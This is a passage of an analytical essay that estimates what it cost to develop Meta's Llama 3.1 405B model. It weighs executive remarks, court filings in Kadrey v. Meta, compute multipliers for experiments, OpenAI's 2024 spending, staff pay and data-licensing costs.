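Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the closest thing to an official figure in an interview with Bloomberg. He said the Llama 3 models cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" in computing power to train, according to *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024), Daily Maverick's reprint of Bloomberg's story from the day of the release.

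He was talking about several models. The story also gives the same amount for "the new model", Llama 3.1, but that name covers three models, and the reporter was probably paraphrasing his remark. Neither sentence says that the 405B model alone cost hundreds of millions.

If Zuckerberg's phrase means at least $200 million and refers only to the 405B run, that run cost at least $6.49 per GPU-hour, more than the $5.50 implied by the AI Index. Spread over the 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three models, $200 million is only $5.09 per hour. At $5.50, those hours would cost $216 million, so his remark is consistent with the Index's price if it refers to all three models.

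At $2 per GPU-hour, $200 million pays for 100 million hours, 3.2 times the 405B run, so Zuckerberg's figure would have to include a lot of experiments. He may instead have meant the purchase price of the chips, about $720 million for the 16,384 GPUs at the price assumed earlier. His remark is too vague to show which he meant, so it isn't good evidence against the lower estimates for the final run.

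### Spending figures from a copyright case

More of Meta's finances became public in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. In *Order on Sealing Requests*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2025) refused to keep Meta's spending on generative AI development secret. He let the parties hide the names of companies Meta was negotiating with, but ordered them to refile their briefs with the spending visible. The order itself gives no amounts.

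In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the authors' lawyers put Meta's investment in generative AI at "tens of billions of dollars" a year. They used the figure, without breaking it down, to argue that Meta could have afforded to pay for books. Even if the total was only $20 billion, the AI Index's $170 million estimate would be less than 1% of it. Most of the money must have gone to other things, presumably including data centers, chips for running chatbots and work on later models.

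A budget for Meta's generative AI department would be narrower, but it would not give the cost of a single model either, because the department also pays people to work on other models and on products such as the Meta AI chatbot. The budget may also leave out chips that another part of the company buys. To estimate the cost of Llama 3.1 405B from such a budget, we would need to know what it covers and how much of it went to that model.

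### Computation for experiments

Developers run many smaller training jobs before the final one to choose the model's design and the mix of training text, and some attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development, including evaluation and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

They had four pieces of evidence:

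- OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3, which added about 14% to the computation of the main run. This leaves out failed runs and other experiments, so the true multiplier was almost certainly higher than 1.14.
- About 63% of the computation for BLOOM went to smaller models, which implies a multiplier of 2.7.
- The developers of OPT-175B, at Meta, put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
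- An estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole found one unit of experimentation for every two of training. That gives a multiplier of 1.5, but "training" here includes retraining and some tuning, so the ratio to final runs alone would be higher.

Cottier and colleagues consider the other three cases more representative than GPT-3, and settled on a value close to 2. They set the upper end of the range at 4 because they judged that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run, though none of the four cases reached that value. They assumed a log-normal distribution between 1.2 and 4, so the median is the square root of 1.2 × 4, or about 2.2.

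For Llama 3.1 405B, the multipliers give 37 million to 123 million GPU-hours, with a median of 68 million. The table prices these hours at the ownership estimate ($1.184 before rounding to $1.18), at $2 per GPU-hour, and at the AI Index's implied price.

| Computation included | GPU-hours | At $1.18 | At $2 | At $5.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405B run only | 30.8 million | $37 million | $62 million | $170 million |
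| All three Llama 3.1 models | 39.3 million | $47 million | $79 million | $216 million |
| Development, low (1.2×) | 37 million | $44 million | $74 million | $204 million |
| Development, median (2.2×) | 68 million | $80 million | $136 million | $373 million |
| Development, high (4×) | 123 million | $146 million | $247 million | $678 million |

Adding the hours for just the 8B and 70B models brings the total to 1.27 times the hours of the 405B run, which is already above the low multiplier. It is debatable whether these models count as part of the 405B's development. Cottier and colleagues counted the smaller versions of GPT-3 and BLOOM, so including the smaller Llama models would be consistent with the multiplier. But Meta released those models for people to use, and might have trained them even without the 405B.

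If the cost of the 405B includes the smaller 8B and 70B models, the median multiplier leaves 28.5 million GPU-hours for everything else, slightly less than the 405B run itself used. If it excludes them, the multiplier is probably too high, because it is drawn partly from BLOOM's smaller models. The cost of experiments is also hard to assign to the 405B alone, since all three models presumably benefited from them. Neither problem affects an estimate for the whole Llama 3.1 family, which should clearly include the smaller models.

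### What OpenAI spent in 2024

Newer evidence suggests that experiments can take a much larger share. Epoch AI analyzed OpenAI's 2024 computing spending using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also reported $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total for research and development, including training, $5 billion.

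Epoch then estimated the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the upper ends gives a cost of about $1.2 billion. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch gave ranges of computation. The upper ends of these ranges would together cost about $370 million at $2 per GPU-hour, if OpenAI's chips were as efficient as Meta's were for Llama.

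Even under these high assumptions, the final runs account for less than a third of the $5 billion. At the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, they cost about $460 million, or about one-eleventh of total research and development spending.

A multiplier of 11 would bring Llama 3.1 405B's total to about 340 million GPU-hours, or $680 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta could have supplied the chips, since that total would occupy about 39,000 H100s for a year and Meta expected to have about 350,000 by the end of 2024, as Daily Maverick reports.

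But OpenAI's ratio covers a company's spending over a year, while Cottier and colleagues' multiplier is for the development of one model. The $5 billion presumably includes work on models that OpenAI released later or never released. It also includes research on video generation and the o-series of reasoning models, which we would not count toward the cost of a text model like Llama. The spending figures are uncertain too, because they come from investor documents dated September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

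OpenAI's spending therefore doesn't justify a multiplier of 11 for Llama, but it makes the low multiplier of 1.2 harder to believe and suggests that 4 is not a firm upper limit.

### Research staff

Cottier and colleagues estimate staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors by the share of their time spent on the model, their annual pay and the length of the project. For most models they assume that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the work, with a median of 20%. Annual pay, including equity, taxes and benefits, ranges from $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000. The count of contributors includes researchers, engineers and managers but not operations or data center staff.

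"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" applied this method to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, or 19% to 33% excluding equity. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably unusually high, because Google's own chips cost it little and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors.

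A similar calculation for Llama 3.1 needs some assumptions. The Llama Team's paper lists more than 500 contributors, so 500 is a convenient round number. Meta released Llama 2 a year before Llama 3.1, which makes one year a reasonable guess for the length of the project. With the median values for time and pay, the cost is

500 people × 20% × $330,000 × 1 year = $33 million.

This cost estimate only illustrates the method. It would double to $66 million if the contributors spent 40% of their time on the project. The contributor list also covers the whole Llama 3 family, so some of these people probably did little work on the 405B.

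The median estimate for development computation is $80 million at the ownership price, and adding the $33 million in staff costs brings the total to $113 million. Staff make up 29% of the total, at the bottom of the range for the four earlier models. With the low and high multipliers, the total ranges from $77 million to $179 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the median total would be $169 million, almost the same as the AI Index's figure for the final run alone. The match is a coincidence, since the two figures cover different spending at different prices.

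If staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost and computation made up the rest, at $80 million, staff would have cost $33 million to $77 million. But Cottier and colleagues warn against extrapolating these shares to later models, and four cases are too few to show whether staff costs rise in proportion to computing costs.

### Training data and annotation

Cottier and colleagues leave out the cost of acquiring training data. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that for Llama 3.1, Meta used public posts from Facebook and Instagram and "proprietary" data sets licensed from other companies, but he didn't name the companies or the prices.

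Meta originally set aside $200 million to license data sets, including $100 million for books, according to *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World that summarizes the unsealed court briefs. If Meta had spent that money on Llama 3.1 405B alone, data would have cost more than the final training run by any of the main estimates.

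However, the $200 million was planned spending, and Meta seems to have abandoned much of the plan. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) explains that Meta tried to negotiate with several major publishers but found licensing harder than expected. Individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the rights to license books for AI training, and no organization could license their works collectively.

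Meta changed its strategy in April 2023, according to a publishers' complaint (reported by Michigan Public, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Kadrey* say that Meta downloaded LibGen, an online library of pirated books, that spring. An engineer then found that LibGen already had 90% of the titles in one publisher's catalog, so Meta did not go ahead with the deal. By the lawyers' account, Meta reconsidered licensing in the summer of 2024, after downloading a larger pirate library and finding that it still had only 5% of the world's books. That was probably too late to affect Llama 3.1, which came out in July.

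The downloaded books could still cost Meta money. In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled in Meta's favor on training, but his ruling covered only the thirteen authors' claims, and he wrote that using copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The publishers sued in May 2026. Their complaint covers several versions of Llama, so any damages would be hard to assign to the 405B.

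Meta has not published what it paid people to judge the model's answers during post-training, so the $113 million total also excludes the cost of annotation. It includes nothing for licensed data either.
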